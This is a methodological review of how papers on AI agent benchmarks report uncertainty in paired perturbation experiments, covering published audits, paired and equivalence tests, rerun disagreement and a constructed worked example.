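Readers can allow for low power, missing reruns or related tasks only if a paper gives enough detail to reveal them. Several research teams have audited published work for such details and all found large gaps, but they checked for different details, and none examined paired perturbation studies as a group.

### What the audits counted

The largest audit, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers language-model benchmarks in general. It started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search and a screening by a language model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined, sampled and scored what it measured. Only 16.0% of the papers, about 71, used uncertainty estimates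 or statistical tests to compare results.

That category combines two practices, so the share with a statistical test may be lower than 16%. It also counts any interval, even one that doesn't suit the data. The figure is fairly rough, because two reviewers coded only 46 of the papers, and their average agreement across all questions was a kappa of 0.52. On a yes-or-no question, that means they agreed about 76% of the time. They probably agreed more often on whether a paper had error bars than on whether its definitions were contested.

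*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) scored ten popular agent benchmarks against a checklist, giving one point for each item satisfied. All ten had limitations in how they reported results, but that count combines missing uncertainty intervals with other reporting problems.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The reports had used different scaffolds, and neither contained enough information to show whether the scores were comparable. Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on older question sets such as GSM8K. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for its disclosure of each of five things: the benchmark version, the scaffold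 and environment, the model settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures.

The agent papers scored 0.38 on average and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the model. A single auditor scored each paper once. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which leaves out fields that don't apply, such as the scaffold description for older question sets. A low score means that a paper left out information, not that its results are wrong, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not check whether the results were correct. None of the five fields covers variances or intervals, so a paper could score 1.0 without reporting an error bar.

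The most direct evidence on repeated runs comes from agent security. According to Bounite and Iklassov, Pathade and colleagues found that most papers in this field report neither variance nor repeated runs, and that a single run can give the wrong ranking of defences. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) also describes single-run or average scores as typical of security benchmarks.

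Bounite and Iklassov also reanalysed the paper that introduced Agent Security Bench. That paper reports 39 effects, from three defences on thirteen models, each as a single value without the number of runs, the seeds or a variance. The median absolute effect is 2.75 points. In Bounite and Iklassov's own experiments, changing only Python's seed moved one agent's attack success rate over a range of 5.0 points, and 32 of the 39 effects are no larger than that.

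The five-point threshold is harsh because it comes from the most sensitive of the seven agents. The other six had ranges of 1.5 to 2.5 points. If the original runs used 400 tasks and the models resembled these seven, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 1.0 to 2.5 points, including the extra variance from a shared seed. The median effect would then be between 1.1 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. Many of the published effects could therefore be either noise or real, and readers cannot tell which from the original paper.

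The audit closest to a paired perturbation experiment concerns compressed language models, which developers often describe as equivalent to the originals. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used preregistered rules to collect 17 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and 16 met the inclusion criteria. None of the 16 had a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent. None came with per-question results for the tasks behind the claim, although three came with such results for other tasks. Five came with too little information for any numerical assessment.

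With only 16 claims, finding no stated margins would be compatible with up to 17% of all such claims stating one, even if the sample were random. Singh limits the conclusion to the audited claims and doesn't call any of them false.

### Missing, unsuitable and overstated uncertainty

Papers can fail to report any uncertainty, report a kind that does not fit the design, or draw a conclusion that a correct interval does not support.

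If a paper reports only two pass rates, readers can't calculate the paired standard error. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks at baseline and 54 under the perturbation. The number of tasks whose result changed could be as low as 6, all losses (pass to fail), or as high as 86, with 46 losses and 40 gains (fail to pass). With 6 changes, the standard error is 2.4 points and the exact McNemar p-value is 0.03. With 86, they are 9.3 points and about 0.6. Readers could calculate both if the paper also reported the numbers of losses and gains.

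An unpaired interval for paired data is usually too wide, so an author who sees two such intervals overlap may miss a real effect. Counting repeated runs of a task as separate tasks usually makes the interval too narrow for a claim about tasks in general.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) may have the second problem. It tested whether malicious text planted in software projects can hijack coding agents. Each of 48 configurations was run on 20 projects with two ways of planting the text, for a total of 1,920 runs, or about 480 per type of task. The paper reports intervals of ±3 to 4 points, about what 480 independent runs would give at moderate attack success rates. But each set of 480 covers the same 20 projects, with 24 runs per project. If runs on the same project had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.3, and the intervals should be ±5 to 7 points for a claim about other projects.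 For a comparison between two configurations, pairing by project would recover some of that precision.

Spread across repeated runs can also measure the wrong quantity. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) states, "The unit of resampling should follow the unit of variation." Scoring one saved run several times, for example, measures only variation in the grader.

*Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) compared ways of giving security requirements to coding agents. An agent built an application three times per condition, and each version was checked with 221 hidden tests. The paper reports the most common number of failures in each condition. To calculate the variance, it divides the sum of squared deviations by three because it treats the three runs as the complete set. This gives the correct variance for those three runs but underestimates the variance of future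 runs by a third on average.

The paper then concludes that differences of 8 and 14 failed tests clearly exceed run-to-run variation. With three runs per condition, there are only 20 ways to reassign the labels, so a two-sided randomisation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10. The 221 test results within a run are also not independent, because they all depend on the application built in that run.

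Two other studies match the interval to a stated source of variation. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) ran the same 50 harmful chemistry requests three times and calculated standard errors across the runs. It states that these errors describe variation on the fixed set of requests and exclude uncertainty from the choice of requests. In *FLYAOC*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents collect facts about fruit-fly genes from scientific papers. Each gene has several facts to find, so they resampled the 100 genes rather than the individual facts.

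A study can resample the right unit and still have an unrepresentative sample. The gene researchers ranked 314 candidates by how much evidence the available papers held and took the top 100, so their intervals apply to well-documented genes. Most benchmarks have the same limit. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the papers they reviewed chose any of their tasks at random, while 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain. An interval over tasks treats the benchmark as a random sample, so researchers who report one need to explain what population the benchmark could plausibly represent.

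A study can measure uncertainty correctly and still overstate its conclusion. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated six combinations of model and condition three times to check whether its single-run results were stable. The standard deviation of the attack success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1. The paper argues that totals over 320 tasks per model are stable despite this variation.

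That argument is plausible for the totals. If all 320 tasks varied independently, and about as much as the tasks in the small cells, their total would have a standard deviation of only about 1 to 2 points. But the repeated runs clearly show that a single run is not stable enough to compare two small cells. The reported means and standard deviations fit cells of about ten and six tasks, in which one changed outcome moves the rate by 10 or 17 points.

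A more common temptation is to treat a non-significant difference as proof that the perturbation had no effect. An *equivalence test* addresses that claim directly, by checking whether the whole 90% interval for the paired difference lies within a margin chosen in advance. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss as large as the margin and one against a gain as large, and requiring both to reject. If the true difference is zero, the number of tasks needed for 80% power is approximately:

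**tasks for an equivalence test = 8.56 × flip rate / margin²**

Singh collected 1,707 paired comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median flip rate was 12%. At that rate, an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points needs about 2,570 questions for 80% power. Singh gives 1,855, but that number provides 80% power for each one-sided test separately, and the chance that both reject is only about 60%. Treating the two sets of results as independent would require about four times as many questions. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those they differed on individual questions.

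One experiment compared two methods of storing a model's weights in 4 bits. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, their scores differed by 0.58 points, but 17.7% of the outcomes differed. By the formula above, showing that the methods were equivalent to within 2 points would have required about 3,780 problems. For a perturbation experiment with a flip rate of 14%, showing equivalence to within 5 points would require about 480 tasks, and more if the true effect is not exactly zero.

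An uncertainty interval cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, because some tasks were impossible by design and the benchmark counted doing nothing on those tasks as a success. A perturbation that made an agent stop acting could therefore appear to improve its performance.

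*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a similar example from attacks on chatbots. An earlier study reported success rates above 80% for prompts about political activities, which OpenAI's policy prohibits. The paper argues that these rates are misleading because the prompts did not accurately represent requests that would violate the policy.

The audits give good evidence that papers leave uncertainty out, but very little on the other two faults:

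| Audit | Sample | Uncertainty missing | Uncertainty of the wrong kind | Conclusion overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 445 benchmark papers | 84% had neither intervals nor tests | Not counted | Not counted for statistical claims |
| Pathade and colleagues | Agent-security papers | Most had neither variance nor repeated runs | No count cited | Single runs can misrank defences |
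| Zhu and colleagues | 10 agent benchmarks | All had reporting limitations of some kind | Not separated | Not counted for statistical claims |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 12 benchmark papers | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Bounite and Iklassov | 39 effects in one paper | All 39 | Not applicable | Not counted |
| Singh | 16 claims of equivalence | 5 reported too little to assess | Not counted | None stated a margin |

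None of these audits counts how often authors use unpaired intervals for paired data, treat runs as tasks, or present variation across seeds as uncertainty about tasks. Corll warns that many agent papers would count repeated runs as independent, but does not measure how many. Kotawala's leaderboard counts concern whether score gaps are large enough to detect, not what papers report.

Nobody appears to have counted how many paired perturbation studies report the four transition cells, rerun both conditions or state whether their conclusion extends beyond the benchmark. Even within security, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a simulated cyber-defence benchmark, describes itself as almost the only audit of how researchers report results on benchmarks that require a sequence of decisions.

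Such a count would be feasible. If the true share were near 16%, a random sample of about 200 papers would estimate it to within 5 percentage points. Two reviewers would need to code every paper, because judging whether an interval fits the design is harder than checking whether an interval exists.

### Cost, large effects and frozen systems

Authors often have good reasons for running each task only once. *Beyond the Payload* cites the cost of running agents in isolated environments and a preference for many different settings over repeated seeds. That choice is sound for a claim about software projects in general, but cost does not justify omitting an interval, because a paired interval needs no extra runs.

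When repeating every condition is too expensive, researchers can repeat only some. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran eight baseline setups three times each and most of its modified setups once. It judged each single run against the baseline's variation across repeated runs, assuming that the modification did not change the amount of noise. The researchers repeated some modified setups to check this assumption.

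The compromise is reasonable, but three runs give a very uncertain estimate of the standard deviation. The difference between one modified run and the average of three baseline runs has a standard error of √(1 + 1/3), or 1.15, times the standard deviation of a single run. If that standard deviation is estimated from the three baseline runs alone, the difference must reach 5.0 estimated standard deviations to be significant in a t-test. Pooling the estimates from four agents on the same benchmark lowers this threshold to 2.7, provided the agents have similar noise levels. Using the outcomes of individual tasks would give a better estimate from the same runs.

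An evaluator can also repeat only a random subset of tasks. In an experiment with 500 tasks and one run per condition, repeating 100 tasks once in each condition adds 20% more runs. If 10% of outcomes differ between repeats, the estimated disagreement rate for each condition has a standard error of 3 percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish a fairly consistent agent from a very inconsistent one.

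A second defence is that some effects are too large for noise to explain. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, built harder versions of three sets of customer-service tasks. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the original sets and between 28% and 61% on the new ones. The tasks differ, so the comparison is unpaired. The smallest gap those ranges allow is 21 points, which would be about 2.4 standard errors if each set had 50 tasks, the fewest in any set in the study, and each task were run once.

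The case is even stronger in the chemistry study, where placing a model inside an agent's software raised its compliance with harmful requests by 48.7 or 70 percentage points, depending on how the researchers combined the three attempts. The difference for each request lies between −1 and 1, so if the mean is 0.487, the smaller of the two increases, the variance is at most 1 − 0.487², or 0.76. With 50 independent requests, the standard error is at most 12.4 points, which puts the increase at least 3.9 standard errors from zero.

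A large effect can be credible without a reported interval, though its size remains uncertain. A missing interval matters much more for the smaller differences that often appear in the same paper, such as the effect of removing one component. The argument that an effect is large enough to be credible without an interval would apply to few of the 39 results for Agent Security Bench.

The third defence is that a frozen system, in which every run repeats exactly, has no randomness to report. *PACE* (2026), which tests a security mechanism for agents, relies on this defence for its component tests. It compares the conditions in one deterministic run with one seed, describes the differences as applying to that set of cases, and makes no claim of statistical significance. This conclusion fits the evidence, though counts of fixes and breaks, which are available from the same run, would still help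 readers.

Fixing an arbitrary choice does not remove its influence on the results. Agent Security Bench results repeated exactly with a fixed seed, but a new seed could change up to 17% of the outcomes. In Singh's experiment, the two compression methods each used a small sample of text to set the compressed weights, and drawing a different sample reversed their ranking in five of eight comparisons. The scoring rule can matter even more. For one model, applying a different rule for extracting the final answer to the same text raised the arithmetic score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

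*Rollout Cards* (2026) lists 37 cases in which different reporting rules led to different figures for success, cost or time. In five of them, the rules applied to exactly the same output or run. These are collected examples, so they do not show how common the problem is, but they illustrate why experiments need to keep the grader fixed as well as the model.

Released files can also lack the information needed for pairing. Agent Security Bench's result files contain no task identifiers, and its software writes results in the order tasks finish. Karamchandani and colleagues therefore could not match individual tasks between conditions, so they combined the five tasks for each tool and repetition, and paired those groups.

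### The minimum a paper should report

Singh proposes five items for comparisons between similar models: a margin chosen in advance, a paired test at that margin, the flip rate beside the net change, the required sample size, and the result for every question. An experiment on an agent also needs details about repeated runs and about everything that could have changed between conditions. A paper should report at least the following:

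1. **The paired results.** Give the number of tasks and all four transition cells for each main comparison. With several runs per condition, give the average pass rates and release the number of passes for each task.
2. **The runs.** State how many runs each task had in each condition, whether the order alternated, and how often repeated runs disagreed in both conditions. If there were no repeats, say so.
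3. **The effect and its interval.** Report the paired difference in percentage points. State whether the interval covers these tasks or tasks like them, and which method produced it.
4. **The independent unit.** Name the unit and give the number of units. Tasks from one template, outcomes from one generated file and tasks that share a reworded prompt should not count as independent without a reason.
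5. **The plan.** List every comparison tested, identify the main one, and state any correction for multiple tests. Give the smallest effect that the experiment could detect with 80% power. A claim of no effect also needs a margin and an equivalence test.
6. **The setup.** Record the versions of the model, scaffold, benchmark and grader, along with the sampling settings, seeds, tool order and dates of the runs. Explain how the authors selected the tasks.
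7. **Runs without a result.** Count them separately in each condition and state how the analysis handled them.
8. **A file of outcomes.** Each row needs a task identifier, the cluster it belongs to, the condition, the run number and the result, with a separate code for runs that failed to measure the agent.

Of these items, only the rerun disagreement rate needs extra runs, and a random subset of tasks is enough for a first estimate. If space is short, the outcome file is the most useful item, because other researchers can use it to recalculate the transition cells, choose a different independent unit or replace an unsuitable test.

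## One constructed experiment analysed by each method

A constructed experiment with a known true effect shows which method comes closest to it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 independent tasks of three kinds:

| Tasks | Number | Success probability at baseline | Under the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Unstable | 30 | 50% | 30% |
| Always fail | 20 | 0% | 0% |
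| All tasks | 100 | 65% | 59% |

The true paired difference is −6 points, and all of it comes from the 30 unstable tasks.

Some real agents show a similar pattern. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks from public Python projects. It solved 10 tasks on every run, 35 on only some runs and 83 on none. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, 28% of model-task combinations had both a success and a failure within three attempts. With three baseline runs per task, the constructed agent would have both outcomes on 22 or 23 of the 100 tasks.

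### A flip rate that hides the effect

Two baseline runs disagree on an average of 15 tasks, half of the unstable ones. A baseline run and a perturbed run also disagree on an average of 15, because an unstable task goes from pass to fail with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and from fail to pass with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, for a total of 0.5. An evaluator who compares the flip rate with baseline reruns would therefore see no effect.

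Rerunning the perturbed condition would help only a little. Its reruns disagree on 12.6 tasks on average, which makes the mean rerun disagreement across both conditions 13.8. The expected number of flips is only 1.2 higher, a difference too small to detect reliably in one experiment because the number of flips has a standard deviation of 2.7.

The direction of the flips is more informative. On average, 10.5 tasks go from pass to fail and 4.5 from fail to pass, while flips between two baseline runs would split evenly. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computer interfaces, reports a real example of an even split. One agent passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome.

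### One run per condition

Suppose the first pair of runs gives these counts, close to the averages:

| | Perturbed: pass | Perturbed: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline: pass** | 54 | 11 | 65 |
| **Baseline: fail** | 4 | 31 | 35 |
| **Total** | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The estimated difference is −7 points. The McNemar tests give p = 0.118 (exact), 0.077 (mid-p) and 0.071 (chi-square without a continuity correction). Newcombe's corrected interval runs from −14.5 to +0.7 points. None of these results is significant, although the perturbation has a real effect.

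That is the usual outcome with this design. Run noise gives the difference a standard deviation of √13.8, or 3.7 points, so a 6-point effect is only 1.6 standard deviations from zero. Over all possible results, the exact test detects the effect 26% of the time and the mid-p test 33%.

*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) excludes comparisons with fewer than 20 discordant pairs as underpowered, which would rule out this one. The cutoff is a reasonable warning, but 15 discordant pairs can still give a significant result if they split 12 to 3.

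The p-value of 0.118 also does not show that the perturbation is harmless. With a flip rate of 15% and one run on 100 tasks, an equivalence test has 80% power only if its margin is at least about 11 points, and few evaluators would call a loss that large negligible.

### Three runs per condition

Two more runs per condition reduce the standard deviation due to run noise to 2.1 points. The true effect is then 2.8 standard deviations from zero, which gives about 80% power for a claim about these tasks.

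Suppose the three baseline runs pass 65, 68 and 62 tasks, an average of 65%, and the three perturbed runs pass 58, 61 and 58, an average of 59%. Among the unstable tasks, one loses three passes under the perturbation, six lose two, nine lose one, nine keep the same number, four gain one and one gains two. The net loss is 18 passes out of 300. Rerun disagreement is 14.7% at baseline and 12.7% under the perturbation. The flip rate, averaged over all nine pairings of a baseline run with a perturbed run, is also 14.7%.

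| Analysis | Standard error (points) | p | 95% interval (points) | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling full runs | – | 0.10 | – | These tasks |
| t-test on the scores of full runs | 2.0 | 0.040 | −11.6 to −0.4 | These tasks |
| Normal test using rerun disagreement | 2.1 | 0.005 | −10.2 to −1.8 | These tasks |
| Shuffling labels within tasks | – | 0.009 | – | These tasks |
| t-test on task differences | 2.3 | 0.010 | −10.5 to −1.5 | Tasks like these |
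| Sign flips on task differences | – | 0.014 | – | Tasks like these |
| Two groups of 300 independent runs | 4.0 | 0.13 | −13.8 to +1.8 | Neither |

Every baseline run scores higher than every perturbed run, but relabelling gives p = 0.10, the smallest p-value it can give with three runs per condition. The t-test on full runs can give smaller p-values, but it estimates the noise from six scores, so its power is about 56%, compared with about 80% for the normal test based on task outcomes.

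That advantage depends on tasks varying independently within a run. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), one model's average score on the same 200 cases ranged from 0.245 to 0.636 over three runs. If the cases had varied independently, the standard error of each average would have been at most 0.035, so something must have shifted many cases at once. The paper therefore adds a t-test on the run averages to its test on the cases, a sensible precaution whenever full runs differ by far more than rerun disagreement predicts.

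For a claim about other tasks, the unit of analysis is again the task average. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, calculates a t interval for single scores from the averages of three runs on each of 394 problems. Nguyen applied a sign-flip test to the task differences on 231 tasks, each run four times per condition. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from its prompts lowered the pass rate by 2.1 points (p = 0.11). The number of solved runs fell on 34 tasks and rose on 20.

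### How the same mistake can widen or narrow an interval

The analysis in the last row of the table treats all 300 runs per condition as separate tasks and ignores the pairing. It gives a standard error of 4.0 points, whereas the correct value for similar tasks is 2.3, so the evaluator would miss an effect that the data support.

For the baseline pass rate alone, the same treatment gives a standard error of 2.8 points. As in the earlier example of pooled runs, this is too small for generalising to similar tasks (the correct value is 4.2 points) and too large for conclusions about these 100 tasks only (1.6 points).

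The standard error of the difference between conditions is too large even for similar tasks, because the unpaired formula includes the variation in task difficulty that pairing removes. If the evaluator had paired the runs and then treated the 300 pairs as independent, the standard error would have been 2.2. This is almost correct because the paired differences from repeated runs of the same task have a correlation of only 0.06 here. With a correlation of 0.95, as for one of Lamberti's models, treating the pairs as independent would make the standard error much too small.

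### More tasks or more runs

With one run per condition, Connor's full formula requires 325 tasks for 80% power. The shorter version given earlier, which uses the same variance with and without an effect, gives 319. Running 300 tasks once per condition gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the task population. Running 100 tasks three times per condition takes the same number of runs and gives 2.3 points. A fourth run on the 100 tasks would lower the standard error to 2.1 points and raise the power for similar tasks from 73% to 83%, and would probably cost far less than writing 200 new tasks.

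The result would be different if the same average loss came from a few tasks. Suppose the perturbation always breaks six of the tasks that used to pass and leaves the unstable tasks with a 50% pass rate. The paired difference is still −6 points, but three runs on 100 tasks now give a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.6 for one run on 300 tasks. Even unlimited runs on the 100 tasks would only reduce the standard error to 2.4. Before adding more runs per task, an evaluator should therefore check whether the losses are spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few.

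### What a hierarchical model adds

In a logistic model, the effect on the unstable tasks is a change of −0.85 in log-odds, since their odds of success fall from 1 to 3/7. Averaged over all 100 tasks, this is the same −6 points. The log-odds figure helps predict the effect on a different mix of tasks. For example, the success rate would fall by 12 points on a 100-task benchmark with 60 such unstable tasks, and would not change if the benchmark had none.

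The per-task probabilities also determine the loss when users run the agent several times per task. The loss grows to 8.5 points with a majority vote of three runs, but shrinks to 0.8 points if a task counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu saw the second pattern when they compared a model before and after further training. Its average pass rate clearly rose, but the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts did not change significantly.

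The usual model assumes that the tasks' log-odds of passing are normally distributed. That assumption fails here because the 70 stable tasks always pass or always fail, which makes their log-odds infinite. To match the pass rates and rerun disagreement, the fitted distribution must have a mean of roughly 2 and a standard deviation of roughly 5. With a single β for every task, the fitted model implies that nearly 60 tasks lose more than one point, when actually 30 tasks lose 20 points each and the others lose nothing.

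This error would be hard to detect with three baseline runs, because the fitted curve predicts about 20 tasks with mixed outcomes and the true average is 22.5. With twenty baseline runs, it would predict about 46 mixed tasks when the real number would be 30. A posterior predictive check on the number of mixed tasks could then detect the misfit.

The average effect in log-odds depends much less on the assumed curve. McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, reviewed the evidence and found that assuming the wrong curve barely changes the estimated effect of a variable that varies within a unit, as a perturbation does within a task. For binary pairs, the estimate can equal the one from conditional logistic regression, which doesn't use the curve at all. In their example, they modelled high blood pressure in 1,378 women over four visits, using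 four very different curves. The estimated trend over visits stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 in log-odds, but the women's predicted levels took on the shape of the assumed curve.

Their results are less reassuring for effects that differ between tasks. If the model assumes that those effects are normally distributed but the true distribution has two peaks, the estimate of the average effect can be biased. In a deliberately extreme simulation, the typical estimate was 0.86 when the true value was 1. With more realistic variation, it was 0.95.

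A model with three groups of tasks would fit the constructed data better. Wang found that success probabilities on real benchmarks are described well by a U-shaped beta distribution, with many tasks near 0% and 100%. But no finite number of runs can prove that a task always fails. In Nguyen's study, two modified agents solved 7 of the 83 tasks that the baseline had never solved, though in only 10 of 664 runs.

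### A real gain at three levels

The choice of unit also changes a conclusion drawn from Nguyen's data. One modified agent solved 118 of 512 runs on the 128 tasks, compared with 97 for the baseline, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. The standard error from run noise is 1.44 points, so the gain is 2.9 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.004) and very probably real for these tasks.

The modified agent did better on 24 tasks, worse on 11 and the same on 93. A sign test with the task as the unit gives p = 0.04, though it ignores the size of the changes. The tasks come from 19 code repositories, and a bootstrap test with the repository as the unit gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0405. Nguyen had set the threshold at 0.025 in advance and recorded the gain as not confirmed.

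Nguyen had good reason to be strict. This was the third modified agent to reach such a test, and each had been the best of several variants in a smaller trial. The first two had led the baseline by 6.2 and 1.0 points in those trials but fell slightly behind it on new tasks. Nguyen calculated that the best of five variants no better than the baseline would still lead it by an average of 2.4 points by chance.

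### Choosing a method

The right method depends on the claim as well as the data. A claim that nothing changed needs the most preparation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets its equivalence bounds in advance, compares two samples from the same model as a check, and resamples whole questions instead of individual rewordings.

| Design | Question | Method | Main assumption | Main failure |
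|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per condition | Did the average pass rate change? | Mid-p McNemar test with a Newcombe interval | Tasks are independent | Misses moderate effects when few tasks flip |
| Several runs, separate randomness for each task | Did it change on these tasks? | Shuffling labels within tasks; interval from rerun disagreement | Tasks vary independently within a run | A shared seed or server fault makes p too small |
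| Several runs, randomness shared across tasks | Did it change on these tasks? | Relabelling full runs, or sign flips on matched runs | Runs are interchangeable, or matched differences are symmetric | Cannot reach p < 0.05 with fewer than four runs per condition, or six matched pairs |
| One or more runs on many tasks | Would it change on similar tasks? | t-test or sign flips on task differences | Tasks resemble random draws from a population | An unrepresentative benchmark, or too few affected tasks |
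| Related tasks or reused wordings | Would it change for new families or wordings? | The same tests on cluster averages | Clusters are independent | Sign flips need at least six clusters |
| Several runs of each task in both conditions | Do effects differ between tasks? | Hierarchical model | The assumed curve fits the task effects | Wrong task-level effects when many tasks always pass or always fail |
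| Reruns of both conditions | Did behavior change, even with no net gain or loss? | Flip rate minus mean rerun disagreement | Runs are independent | Misses small changes in probability |
| Any design with a margin fixed in advance | Is the change too small to matter? | Equivalence test on the paired difference | The margin reflects a real decision | Needs many tasks or runs when outcomes often flip |
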